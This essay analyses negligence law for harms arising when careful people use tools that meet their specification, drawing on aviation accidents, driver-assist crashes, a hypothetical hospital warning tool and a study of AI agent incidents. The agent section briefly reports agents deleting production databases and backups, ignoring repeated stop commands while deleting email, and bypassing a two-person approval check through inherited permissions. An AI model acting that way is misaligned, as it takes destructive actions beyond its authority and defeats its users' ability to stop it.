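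The Honda in San Antonio was visible from about 400 metres. In Philadelphia the stopped cars were visible from at least 160 metres, at the edge of the window for a driver at that speed. Another car then swerved out of the way just ahead of the Ford and may have blocked the view until late. The NTSB couldn't tell whether it had, because the module that tracks vehicles ahead had saved only two seconds of data before the impact. In San Antonio the same type of module saved no data about the crash.

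### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes, the external probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed. The autopilot could not fly without a reliable speed, so it disconnected, as designed, and left two co-pilots in control while the captain was resting.

The probes cleared within about a minute. The aircraft would probably have flown on safely if the pilots had kept its angle and engine power steady, but the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings stopped producing enough lift to hold it up. The crew never recognised the stall. Less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft hit the ocean, killing all 228 people on board.

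The design of the aircraft's stall warning made the stall harder to recognise. The warning sounded for almost a minute and then stopped, because its designers had made it go silent when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, where the sensors behind it become unreliable. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the speed reading rose and the warning came back. When he pulled the nose up again, the warning stopped. France's accident investigators described this in their final report in 2012. The warning followed its specification, as did the computer that froze the controls of Leveson's chemical reactor.

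French judges have disagreed for years about whether anyone fell below a standard of care in the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. Investigating magistrates dropped the case against Airbus, which built the aircraft, and Air France in 2019. Appeal judges sent the two companies to trial in 2021, and the trial court acquitted both in April 2023, according to a summary by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), the city's court of appeal. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the trial court did find imprudence, but no indisputable causal link between it and the crash.

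In an interaction harm, the person and the tool together cause harm although neither breached a standard. The 2023 ruling instead found a breach, in the form of imprudence, but held that it had not been proven to cause the crash. The two are easy to confuse because neither ends in a conviction. Criminal courts also require more certainty than civil courts. In an English or American claim for damages, the families would have had to show only that the imprudence probably caused the crash.

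On 21 May 2026 a French court of appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter over a 2009 crash and fined each €225,000, the maximum. The court held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026).

The court's list of faults, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), includes Airbus' choice of what to show on the cockpit's fault display. In the court's view, a general message in the first seconds explaining what had caused the failure would have let the crew respond properly. The court held that Airbus should have provided this message after the first incidents in which three probes failed, and that not doing so contributed to the deaths in an "indirect but certain" way. It faulted Air France for missing or unsuitable training, and rejected the defence that the pilots' mistakes alone caused the crash.

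If that judgment is right, the accident fails the second condition, and the airline's training adds a fault that belongs to neither the pilots nor the aircraft. The earlier probe failures are the most persuasive part of the reasoning, since they show that Airbus could have seen the need for a clearer message before anyone died. The claim about causation is weaker, because the crew had a stall warning for almost a minute and did not act on it, so it is hard to be certain that another message would have changed what they did.

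The pilots' role is the part of the case most like an interaction harm. They had to fly by hand at high altitude without reliable speed readings, and the airline had not prepared them well for it. Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and landed safely, which suggests the task was manageable. But a pilot who fails at something he was never properly trained for isn't necessarily careless.

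Seventeen years after the crash, courts have ruled both ways on whether Airbus was negligent, and the case may not be over. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), a statement issued on the day of the judgment, Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court. The company pointed out that the conviction contradicted both the acquittal and the prosecutors' submissions at the first trial. Air France said it would appeal too. According to Airways Magazine's *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, the court will not re-examine the facts, but it can uphold the conviction, annul it or order another trial.

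### The collision over Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on crossing paths. Each carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft by radio and, if two get too close, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. It works separately from air traffic control, and the controller can't see its instructions to the pilots.

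The controller, who worked for the Swiss company Skyguide in Zurich, noticed the danger 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The controller repeated his instruction, unaware that it now conflicted with the one from TCAS. The aircraft collided at just under 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people on board, most of them children on the Tupolev.

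This accident meets the third condition better than any other here. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, and everyone aboard both aircraft died. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended, and they would have missed each other. The controller's instructions alone would probably have prevented the collision too. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the moment of impact, so if the Boeing had had no TCAS and had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed well below it.

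There is a good case that the Tupolev's crew met the standard of care. International rules did not yet state plainly that pilots must follow TCAS over a controller. The Tupolev's own operations manual treated the controller's instructions as a primary means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional aid, while Western crews were mostly taught to put TCAS first. The controller gave an urgent order, and TCAS contradicted it seven seconds later. A pilot who follows his manual in that situation can hardly be called careless. TCAS also worked as specified. It could not detect that a controller had given an instruction, and it was designed on the assumption that both crews would follow its commands.

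Problems in the control room also contributed to the accident, so an analyst might call it an interaction harm only if they looked just at the cockpit and the machine. The controller was alone and covering two workstations, because Skyguide had for years tolerated one controller resting while the other worked. Technicians were doing maintenance, so his main radar system was running in a reduced mode without its visual warning of conflicts, and the main telephone lines were down. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their screens and tried to call Zurich, but could not get through. German investigators named the late detection of the conflict and the Tupolev's descent against TCAS as the immediate causes. They also listed Skyguide's staffing and the contradictory international rules on TCAS.

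In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Of those convicted, three managers received suspended prison sentences and the fourth person received a fine. The controller never faced trial because a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him in 2004.

The convictions look sound even without hindsight. Letting one person run two workstations during maintenance, with no working telephone, removed several layers of protection, and another controller was in the building. The case still shows how an interaction harm could arise. If the Zurich centre had been fully staffed and the controller had an excusable reason for spotting the conflict late, the two crews would still have received the same two instructions. The remaining fault would lie with the international authorities that had allowed inconsistent rules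 about which instruction takes priority, and a bereaved family would have found them much harder to sue than Skyguide.

### Incidents involving AI agents

The autopilot and TCAS followed fixed rules, and professional crews had trained to use them. AI agents do a much wider range of tasks for people with no special training. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest collection of cases so far.

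The researchers started with 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents, which rely mostly on news reports. They searched by product name, tag and words in the title, removed duplicates, and checked 950 candidates against the original reports. They excluded cases with no real agent, no actual failure, or no breakdown between an agent and a person, which left 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They defined an agent broadly, and about two-thirds of the cases involved systems with little autonomy, such as chatbots and voice assistants.

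Two researchers then sorted the incidents into 12 failure modes, which they had revised over more than sixteen rounds. One incident could belong to several modes. When both coded the same 139 incidents independently, they agreed well on the modes, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.74 and 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Failure mode | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
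|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| Someone saw the failure but had no real chance to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the system or hand over to a person, and it didn't work | 42 | 25 | 17 |

Undetected failure therefore appears in 22% of the incidents and failed intervention or handoff in 6%. These correspond roughly to the ward's missed emergencies and a driver's failed takeover. The middle row changes most with autonomy. In one of its cases, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in about nine seconds, less time than some drivers need to regain steady control of a car.

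These numbers don't count interaction harms, because the researchers did not judge whether anyone was negligent. Many of their examples fail the three-part test. The consultancy Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report to an Australian government department with invented academic references, which an outside academic found after publication. Someone at Deloitte should have looked them up, as the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* should have done with their citations. In another case, a researcher at Meta watched an agent start deleting her email in bulk. It kept going despite her repeated commands to stop, which makes it defective by almost any standard. She lost more than 200 messages before she reached her computer and ended the program.

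The way the collection was built also makes clean cases harder to find. It included only records that described an agent's failure, but in a clean case the tool meets its specification. A warning tool that stays silent one time in ten is unlikely to make the news if its specification states that rate.

Wang and colleagues caution that the news reports they drew on probably over-represent severe harm, consumer products and the English-speaking world. Such reports rarely cover failures that a company caught internally, and they can't cover failures that nobody noticed. The databases don't record how independently the agent was working, how many steps it took after the last human input, or whether anyone could have undone the result. These limits affect the count of undetected failures most, because all 152 cases eventually came to light.

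The researchers also tested their search by checking a random sample of 280 records it had excluded, and found 23 that belonged in the collection. If that rate holds for all 2,775 excluded records, the search missed about 230 incidents, and the collection contains roughly three-quarters of the relevant cases in the two databases. None of the 23 needed a new failure mode, which supports the list of modes, but the counts describe only what was published.

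They mainly argue that a failure depends heavily on how someone set up the agent. The same model doing the same task can be harmless if it has to ask before acting and disastrous if it doesn't. They conclude that whoever chose the configuration is partly responsible. This suggests that in many agent incidents that look like bad luck, someone other than the user skipped a precaution. The precaution may not have been worth taking, though, because constant requests for approval slow the work down and people soon start to approve without reading.

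The facts of an outage at Amazon in December 2025 can support different verdicts. In the press account summarised by Wang and colleagues, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, assigned a coding agent called Kiro to fix a bug. The agent decided to delete the environment it was working on and rebuild it, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Changes to live systems normally needed two people's approval, but the agent had inherited the engineer's elevated permissions and bypassed that check.

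In a public reply to the *Financial Times*, which broke the story in February 2026, Amazon attributed the outage to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not to AI. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, and said the disruption was limited to one service in one region.

Both accounts can be true. Someone gave the agent more access than it needed, and the agent used that access for a drastic solution to a small problem. In Amazon's version, the person was at fault, so the case fails the first condition. The press version also raises doubts about the tool, because a careful engineer asked to fix a bug would probably have checked before deleting a live environment. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to prefer its own version. Which version is right would matter little to someone harmed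 by the outage, since Amazon made the tool, employed the engineer and set the permissions, but it would matter a great deal to a small firm that bought the same agent and gave it the same access.

Amazon tightened its review requirements after the accident. This fix was easy and obvious, which suggests ordinary negligence, but fixes usually look obvious once people know what went wrong.

### Why clean cases are rare

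Part of the explanation is that the NTSB exists to prevent the next accident, so it looks for what people could have done differently. Its report on the two Ford crashes makes six new recommendations, two to Ford and four to the government. A recommendation isn't a finding of negligence, and federal law keeps the agency's reports out of lawsuits for damages. But readers told that Ford should change its attention timer may easily conclude that Ford should have changed it earlier.

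A precaution that looks worthwhile after an accident may not have been worth taking beforehand. Suppose a company could take any of 200 precautions, each costing $1 million. Each would prevent a different accident that has a 1% chance of happening and would cause a $20 million loss. The expected loss from each accident is $200,000, less than the cost of preventing it, so under the Hand test the company may reasonably skip all 200 precautions. On average, two of the accidents will happen. After each, an investigator will find that the company could have spent $1 million to avoid a $20 million loss, and a court may well call the omission negligent. But taking all the precautions would have cost $200 million and prevented an average of $40 million in losses.

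An investigator who starts from the accident sees only the precaution that turned out to matter. Experiments on hindsight suggest that people find this hard to correct for even when they try, which bears on how jurors and judges assign blame. Most of the findings of fault here are still fairly well supported by evidence from before the accidents. Airbus knew of earlier probe failures, Skyguide had tolerated thin night staffing for years, and the San Antonio driver had a warning eight seconds before the crash. The case against Ford's timer is weaker, and so is any claim that another cockpit message would have saved flight 447.

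Investigators can also widen the search until they find someone at fault. The three-part test examines a person and a tool, but at Überlingen and in the Air France case the courts found fault mainly with companies that had trained, staffed or equipped the people involved. Almost every pilot, nurse or driver works for an organisation that has made hundreds of decisions about the job, and at least one of those decisions will usually look bad after a death. This helps injured people, since an organisation can pay compensation. It also means that a finding of no fault at the controls seldom settles whether anyone else was at fault.

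These cases don't show that interaction harms are rare. Investigators study crashes because they are easy to notice, yet Ford learned of the San Antonio crash only two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month afterwards, from the investigators. The 40 patients on the ward would attract much less attention. Each was already seriously ill, the tool raised no alarm, and the nurses did what they did every day, so each death would seem to result from the patient's illness. The hospital could discover the pattern by comparing how often nurses missed unflagged emergencies before and after the tool arrived, but it would have little reason to check because total deaths had fallen by half.

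## What does negligence law do when everyone took reasonable care?

Suppose the family of one of the 50 patients who die on the hypothetical ward learns that the warning tool gave no alert and that the nurse then checked the patient only briefly. They sue the nurse, the hospital and the tool's developer for negligence. If the example's assumptions hold, all three claims fail because nobody breached a standard of care, although the family could probably prove the other elements of negligence.

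### The claim, element by element

The nurse and the hospital clearly owe their patients a duty of care, whether or not they use AI. The developer's position is less certain. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement published in July 2026, sets out how English courts would probably approach such claims, but it does not bind them. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's account of the statement, the maker of a narrow medical tool may owe patients a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for staff to detect. The ward's tool fits that description. A company that makes a general-purpose model is less likely to owe a duty, because it can't foresee most of the model's uses.

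When everyone took reasonable care, a negligence claim fails because no one breached their duty. English courts judge a professional by the Bolam test, under which she is not negligent if a responsible body of her profession would have done the same and its view withstands logical analysis. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), this test is likely to remain central when clinicians use AI. If a clinician reasonably relies on a tool and the tool is wrong, the defence will argue that there was no breach.

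The ward's nurse has a slightly harder case than that clinician. She needs other nurses to testify that spending less time on unflagged patients is sensible when the tool has already found nine in ten emergencies. Showing that most nurses do the same isn't enough, since a lapse can be common without anyone thinking it proper. Many nurses would probably testify to that, but fewer might defend missing half of the emergencies the tool didn't flag.

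The hospital would be liable for its nurse's negligence, but she wasn't negligent. It can't be vicariously liable for the tool either, because a tool is not a person, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains. It could still be liable under a separate duty to keep patients safe, which it can't delegate. A&O Shearman reports the UK taskforce's view that a public hospital trust could have to pay for harm caused by a fault in another company's tool, even if the trust had taken all reasonable steps. But the ward's tool worked as specified, so this duty may not help the family. To prove negligence, they must find a fault in the hospital's own decisions. Buying the tool was reasonable, since it halved the number of missed emergencies, so the best candidate is the hospital's failure to keep up the old level of checking.

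That claim is stronger than it first appears. Suppose returning to the old level would take ten extra minutes for each of the 19,100 unflagged patients. That comes to about 3,200 hours of nursing, or 80 hours for each of the 40 lives. Under the Hand test, a hospital that could buy those hours and chose not to would be negligent, because 80 hours of a nurse's pay is very little compared with the value of a life. The 40 deaths are free of fault only if the hospital can't get the nurses, if the nurses would save more lives elsewhere, or if the extra checks wouldn't work. It is plausible that the checks wouldn't work, because an additional nurse would also find only one emergency in 191 patients and might relax too.

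The developer built a tool that meets its specification and misses no more emergencies than nurses do. The family could argue that the developer should have tested the tool and the nurses together. They would then have to identify a precaution that such a trial would have led to, and show that it would have worked.

### Proving causation

The family must also prove that the breach caused the death. In an American civil case, according to Lawfare, that means showing a likelihood of more than 50%. English courts apply the same standard. Suppose the nurses' relaxed checking was a breach. Of the 50 patients who died, 40 would have lived if the nurses had checked as they used to. Each patient therefore had an 80% chance of being one of those 40, so every family can meet the standard.

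The result depends heavily on how much the nurses relaxed. If they still caught 85 of the 100 emergencies that the tool missed, 15 patients would die. Ten would have died anyway, so reliance on the tool would explain only five deaths. For each family, the chance that reliance caused the death would be 33%, so none could prove causation.

| Unflagged emergencies the nurses catch | Deaths | Deaths due to reliance | Each family's chance | Families who can prove causation |
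|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 50 | 40 | 80% | 50 |
| 75 of 100 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 25 |
| 80 of 100 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 |
| 85 of 100 | 15 | 5 | 33% | 0 |

The hospital pays for 50 deaths when reliance is severe, although it caused 40, and for none when reliance is mild. A hospital could reduce its liability from 25 deaths to zero by raising the nurses' catch rate from 75% to 80%, and would then gain nothing from raising it further.

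Courts could avoid this all-or-nothing result by awarding each family a share of full damages equal to its chance. Fifty families at 80% would together receive the equivalent of 40 full awards, and 15 families at 33% would receive the equivalent of five. Many American states allow something similar when a doctor's negligence reduces a patient's chance of recovery. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the idea for medical negligence in *Gregg v Scott* (2005).

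Evidence about a particular patient can also change the odds. If a man's skin had been grey for an hour, the old ward's nurses would almost certainly have noticed, so his family's chance is well above average. A patient whose only symptom was slight confusion has a weaker case.

### Is "nurses without the tool" the right comparison?

Comparing the team with nurses working alone is a good way to count the people the pairing harmed. A court applying the but-for test makes a narrower comparison, between what happened and what would have happened if the defendant had not been careless but everything else, including the tool, had stayed the same. Clyde & Co stress that a claimant must show what would probably have happened with reasonable care, which may be difficult if nobody can reproduce what the AI would have generated.

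For the nurse, both comparisons give 80%, because removing the tool and restoring her vigilance would save the same patients. For the developer, they can differ. Suppose it carelessly left out the better sensor, which would have halved the tool's misses. The better tool would have flagged about 25 of the 50 patients who died. The chance that the omission caused any given death is then exactly 50%, which falls short of "more likely than not," so the developer would pay nothing for 25 avoidable deaths.

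The UK statement suggests that experiments, including simulations with different inputs or safeguards, could help to prove causation. Experts can't rerun a nurse's attention in this way, but if the hospital kept detailed enough recordings of the patients' readings, they could estimate what the better sensor would have detected and separate the 25 families from the rest.

The comparison with unaided nurses also gets weaker as nurses lose skill. If unaided nurses would catch only 75 of the 100 cases the tool misses, removing the tool would save only 25 of the 50 patients who die, and no family could prove that their relative would have lived without it.

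Eventually, running the ward without the tool might not be a lawful alternative. The UK statement gives the example of a radiologist who could be negligent for *not* using an AI system that is good at finding tumours. If every careful hospital uses the tool, a judge has little reason to imagine a careful hospital without it. The judge would more naturally compare what happened with the best practical way of combining nurses and the tool, and a family would have to show what that was.

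### Why the remaining loss stays with the victim

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard model of these accidents in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). His model has an injurer and a victim, both of whom can take care, but it also works for a hospital and a developer. Let h be what the hospital spends on care for each patient, d what the developer spends, p(h, d) the probability of an accident given both amounts, and L the loss if it happens. The total cost is

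h + d + p(h, d) × L.

The efficient levels of care make this total as small as possible. Each party should add care until another dollar of it reduces the expected loss by only a dollar. Because p depends on the care both parties take, the efficient level for the hospital depends on how much care the developer takes. Invented figures, in dollars per patient, illustrate this.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected loss | Total |
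|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $30 | $30 |
| Only the hospital or only the developer | $4 | $18 | $22 |
| Both | $8 | $10 | $18 |
| Both, and the hospital adds a second check | $13 | $7 | $20 |

The total is lowest when both take care and the hospital skips the second check, which costs $5 and prevents only $3 of losses. If courts set the standard of care at that level, a hospital that skipped its $4 of care while the developer was careful would be liable for the whole expected loss of $18, so the hospital takes care. The developer takes care for the same reason.

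That leaves an expected loss of $10 per patient, which patients bear because neither the hospital nor the developer was negligent. Even if the hospital had to pay the $10, it wouldn't add the second check, because the check costs $5 and would save only $3 in damages. In this model, negligence law gets everyone to take the right amount of care, and the lack of compensation doesn't mean the law has failed.

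### Activity levels

The number of accidents depends on how much people do something, which economists call the activity level, as well as on how carefully they do it. A driver can reduce her risk by driving slowly or by driving less. For an AI tool, the activity level includes how many wards use it and for which patients.

Suppose that on a ward where few people are seriously ill, the tool saves the hospital and the developer $12 per patient but brings the patients no benefit. The hospital and developer spend $8 of that on precautions and keep $4, so they gain by using the tool. But the patients bear another $10 in expected losses, so using the tool there costs society $6 more per patient than it saves.

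When everyone took reasonable care, negligence law leaves the loss with the victim, who in a hospital is the patient. *Loss-sharing between Nonnegligent Parties* (Dari-Mattiacci, Lovat and Parisi, 2014) summarises Shavell's result that whoever bears this residual loss chooses the right level of activity, while anyone who doesn't bear it does too much. Bearing the loss might usefully discourage pedestrians from crossing a busy road too often, but hospital patients don't choose how often to have emergencies.

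Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) explain in *Sharing Residual Liability* why it is difficult for courts to treat excessive use as negligent. A court can usually find out whether someone took a precaution, but it may not know how much of an activity took place, and it will struggle to judge what the activity was worth. They note that economists sometimes use "activity level" for any precaution that courts do not consider. A developer's long-term research into how nurses respond to silence could easily be such a precaution.

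### Sharing the loss between faultless parties

When both sides took reasonable care, courts normally place the whole loss on one of them, the victim under negligence or the injurer under strict liability. Carbonara and colleagues examine dividing it instead. In the seventeenth century, the lawyers Hugo Grotius and Samuel Pufendorf already thought that if neither side was at fault, there was no more reason to leave the whole loss with the victim than to move all of it to the injurer.

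Sharing a loss doesn't make people less careful if only those who took reasonable care can share it. Economists' long-standing objection, that people who pay only part of a loss will take less care, applies when careless people can share their losses too. Suppose the hospital and the developer each pay $3 of the residual $10 and patients bear $4. A careful hospital now spends $7 in total, still far less than the $18 it would pay if it were careless. On the ward where the tool saves $12 per patient, the hospital and developer would pay $14 between them, so they would stop using it. Some excessive use would remain, because they would still use a tool that saved $16, although its full cost is $18.

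Carbonara and colleagues find that sharing the loss can be better than an all-or-nothing rule even for people who don't mind risk, especially when the parties face similar conditions of risk. A practical problem is deciding who should share the loss. Under negligence law, the injurer is someone whose greater care would have prevented the accident. When no one was negligent, the family might name the hospital, the developer, the sensor's manufacturer and the company that trained the nurses, and each could say it merely took part.

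Guerra, Parisi and Pi avoided some of this difficulty when they applied the theory to robots in 2022. They proposed "manufacturer residual liability", under which operators and victims pay for accidents caused by their own negligence and the manufacturer pays for the rest. The manufacturer would have a reason to invest in safety research that no court would require. It would also raise its price to cover the expected payments, which would discourage operators from using robots where the benefit is small.

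In the ward example, the developer would pay for deaths among unflagged patients. It would soon discover that nurses were catching half of the tool's misses, not the nine-tenths it had assumed, so the better sensor was worth five times what it had thought. But the hospital would have little financial reason to look for improvements beyond reasonable care, even if it could make them more easily than the developer.

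### Should the user or the developer pay?

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert who gets advice from an AI before choosing between a safe action and a risky one that sometimes harms a client. The AI is reliable with probability ρ, and otherwise its advice is random, so the advice is right with probability (1 + ρ)/2. The developer can pay to raise ρ, but the expert can't see how much the developer spends. Before acting, the expert can pay to check whether the advice is reliable, though the check is imperfect.

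Suppose ρ is 0.8, so the advice is right 90% of the time, and the risky action would harm one client in five. After reassuring advice, the expert should put the chance of harm at only 2.7%. Checking then seems hardly worth the trouble, and the ward's nurses look less closely at unflagged patients for much the same reason.

Making the expert liable gives her the right incentives to check and to choose between the actions, but gives the developer no reason to improve the AI. Making the developer liable does the reverse. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that liability for the expert is better only if it leads her to check and checking is critical. Once the AI is good enough that checking is unnecessary, the developer should be liable. Before that point, a modest improvement in the AI can backfire, because experts may stop checking while their checks are still valuable. Better human checking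 can also backfire by leading to a less accurate AI.

They also consider making the developer liable unless the expert failed to supervise the AI. This rule leaves even fewer situations in which it is best to make the expert liable, but a court would have to be able to tell whether she had supervised it.

The model assumes that experts can check a tool's predictions if they put in the effort. But the nurses in the Ohio State experiment had the patients' data in front of them and still couldn't reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. If liability can't make people better at checking, the model's reasoning supports making the developer pay for the harm. In the model somebody always pays, whereas under ordinary negligence law a harmed client may get nothing if the expert and the developer were both careful.

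### Selbst's argument and the replies

Selbst argues that AI could make injuries without fault the norm rather than the exception. Much AI is useful because it finds patterns that people can't, so a doctor who receives a surprising recommendation from such a system has no principled basis for rejecting it. If using the system was reasonable, it can't be unreasonable to miss an error that no human could detect. A court must either hold her liable for every such error, which amounts to strict liability, or for none.

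Selbst gives the example of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. It had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, probably because they noticed breathing problems early and received urgent treatment. Its designers had built it to be inspected, so doctors could see that the pattern made no medical sense. But if the model had found a link between pneumonia and skin cancer, a doctor could have seen the link and still not known whether to believe it.

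Negligence law usually adapts as people learn how a technology fails. Selbst doubts that this will happen quickly with AI, because companies keep failures secret, the same system can behave differently in different places, and new versions arrive before courts have understood the old ones. His suggested remedies include a public collection of failures. He doesn't want users to escape their duties by buying "a fancier computer" and leaving the manufacturer to pay.

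In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) replies that scholars exaggerate how different AI is. He points out that courts already handle medical cases in which nobody can be sure what a treatment would have achieved, and he favours targeted changes to the law over a new system. The UK taskforce is similarly confident that judges can extend existing principles step by step.

This reply is more convincing about causation than about breach. Judges have much experience with uncertain causes, but that doesn't help a claimant if the defendant took reasonable care. Selbst accepts that negligence law has always left some accident victims without compensation. He thinks the law fails only if such cases become so common that people want AI users held to account, and nobody yet knows how common they are.

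On the ward, a nurse who examines an unflagged patient can usually see that something is wrong, so Selbst's argument about undetectable errors doesn't apply there either. The difficulty is the other one he raises, that people can't stay alert indefinitely. This leaves more room for the law to adapt, because hospitals can learn when to distrust a tool. He cites a study of an AI system for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, at Duke University's hospitals, where staff developed new expertise about the system as they used it. Once such knowledge is widespread, ignoring it can be negligent.

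### Doctrines that make negligence easier to prove

Courts sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. He couldn't show what anyone inside had done, but the court inferred negligence because barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless.

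The Supreme Court of California went further in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). Joseph Ybarra woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and sued the doctors, nurses and hospital owner involved in his care. Because he had been unconscious, he couldn't say who had hurt him. The court held that everyone who had controlled his body or the instruments could be called on to explain what had happened. At the retrial, staff testified that they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury, but the judge still found against the defendants.

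A patient harmed by a human-AI team is in a similar position. The nurse, the hospital and the developer have the records, and each may blame the others. But the inference of negligence in *Ybarra* depended on the rarity of the injury, since a healthy shoulder doesn't usually get injured during an appendix operation unless someone was negligent. On the ward, careful staff miss 50 emergencies in every 1,000. Suppose carelessness causes another five deaths. Only five of the 55 deaths would then involve negligence, so a court that inferred it from a death would be wrong ten times out of eleven. The inference makes more sense when an AI agent deletes a company's database and its backups, because that seldom happens when everyone has been careful.

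Htin proposes presuming the developer negligent whenever an AI system causes harm that nobody can explain. The developer could rebut the presumption by proving that it had followed a recognised process for managing risk. This would help people injured by a developer that had skipped its tests and kept poor records. The presumption would not apply to the harm on the ward, which is easy to explain, and the developer there would rebut it anyway.

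Other doctrines make causation easier to prove. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed cancer from asbestos after several employers negligently exposed them to it. Scientists couldn't identify whose asbestos was responsible. The House of Lords accepted that it was enough for an employer's breach to have materially increased the risk. *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), a commentary by the barristers' chambers Deka Chambers, quotes the UK statement's suggestion that the "black box" nature of AI might also lead courts to approach causation differently.

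If a court applied *Fairchild* to the ward where nurses catch 85% of unflagged emergencies, all 15 families might succeed because relaxed checking raised the number of deaths from 10 to 15, even though the chance that it caused any particular death is only 33%. But the families would first need to prove that the relaxed checking was a breach. "Material contribution to damage", which the UK statement also considers available for AI harms, requires a breach too. As Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains, it applies when several parties have each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm.

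A more modest rule about missing records may be the most useful change. According to A&O Shearman's account of the UK statement, courts can draw inferences in a claimant's favour if the defendant's failure to keep records contributed to the uncertainty. This would encourage hospitals to record when the tool gave no alert and when nurses checked. The records would expose hidden negligence and make it easier to show that a nurse had taken care.

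### The case for letting losses lie where they fall

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defended the traditional rule in *The Common Law* (1881), writing that "sound policy lets losses lie where they fall" unless there is a special reason to interfere. Moving a loss from one person to another costs money and doesn't undo the harm. If the hospital did nothing wrong, making it pay shifts the loss from one innocent party to another, and in Shavell's model doing so wouldn't lead to more care.

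The tool also benefited the patients before anyone knew who would fall ill, because it cut the chance that an emergency on the ward would be missed from 10% to 5%. Almost everyone would prefer the ward with the tool. If the hospital had to pay for the 40 patients it lost but received nothing for the 90 it saved, it might not buy the tool, which would leave patients worse off.

These are good reasons not to call the hospital negligent, but weaker reasons to leave the families with nothing. A patient who would accept the tool in advance would probably also accept a slightly more expensive ward if the hospital agreed to pay his family should he be one of the 40. A hospital can usually spread the cost more easily than a bereaved family can. The argument about care also leaves out activity levels, meaning how much the hospital uses the tool, since patients can't stop a hospital from using it where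 it does little good.

A tool also may not lower every patient's risk. Selbst imagines that a maker tests only the overall accuracy of a diagnostic tool that helps men much more than women. The ward's tool could even raise some patients' risk. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 emergencies happen to patients whose heart medicine keeps their pulse slow, and the tool misses all of them. Nurses used to miss five of these patients and now miss 25, so the patients' chance of being missed rises from 10% to 50%. Everyone else's chance falls to less than 3%, and the ward still has 50 deaths in total.

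If the hospital knew that patients taking the medicine were at much greater risk, it could have nurses pay special attention to them at little cost, and failing to do so would be ordinary negligence. If nobody could reasonably have known, these patients would bear that risk so that others could be safer, and their families would have no claim in negligence.

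## Can product liability or the duties of organisations fill the gap?

A sceptic would say that the ward example is wrong to assume nobody was at fault. Over-reliance is well documented, so a developer who sells a warning tool to busy nurses can predict it. If a different design would have kept the nurses checking, the developer sold a badly designed tool. If no such design exists, the hospital should have reorganised the nurses' work before switching the tool on. On this view, either the developer or the hospital was at fault for most of the 40 deaths, and few harms are faultless.

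The investigated accidents mostly support the sceptic, since in nearly all of them someone had failed to take a fairly obvious precaution. But a harm can be easy to predict and still cost too much to prevent, a problem courts have dealt with for decades in cases about badly designed products.

### When is a design defective?

American courts developed strict products liability in the middle of the twentieth century. As Lawfare explains, mass production had put manufacturing methods beyond most buyers' understanding, and the new rule could make a manufacturer pay even if it had taken all reasonable care. The rule is strictest for manufacturing defects, in which one item departs from its design, such as a cracked bottle. The ward's tool performs as specified, so the family would have to argue that the design itself is defective.

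Courts have two main tests for a defective design. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. This is similar to applying the Hand test to a product. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Most courts now combine the two tests, according to the casebook *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*.

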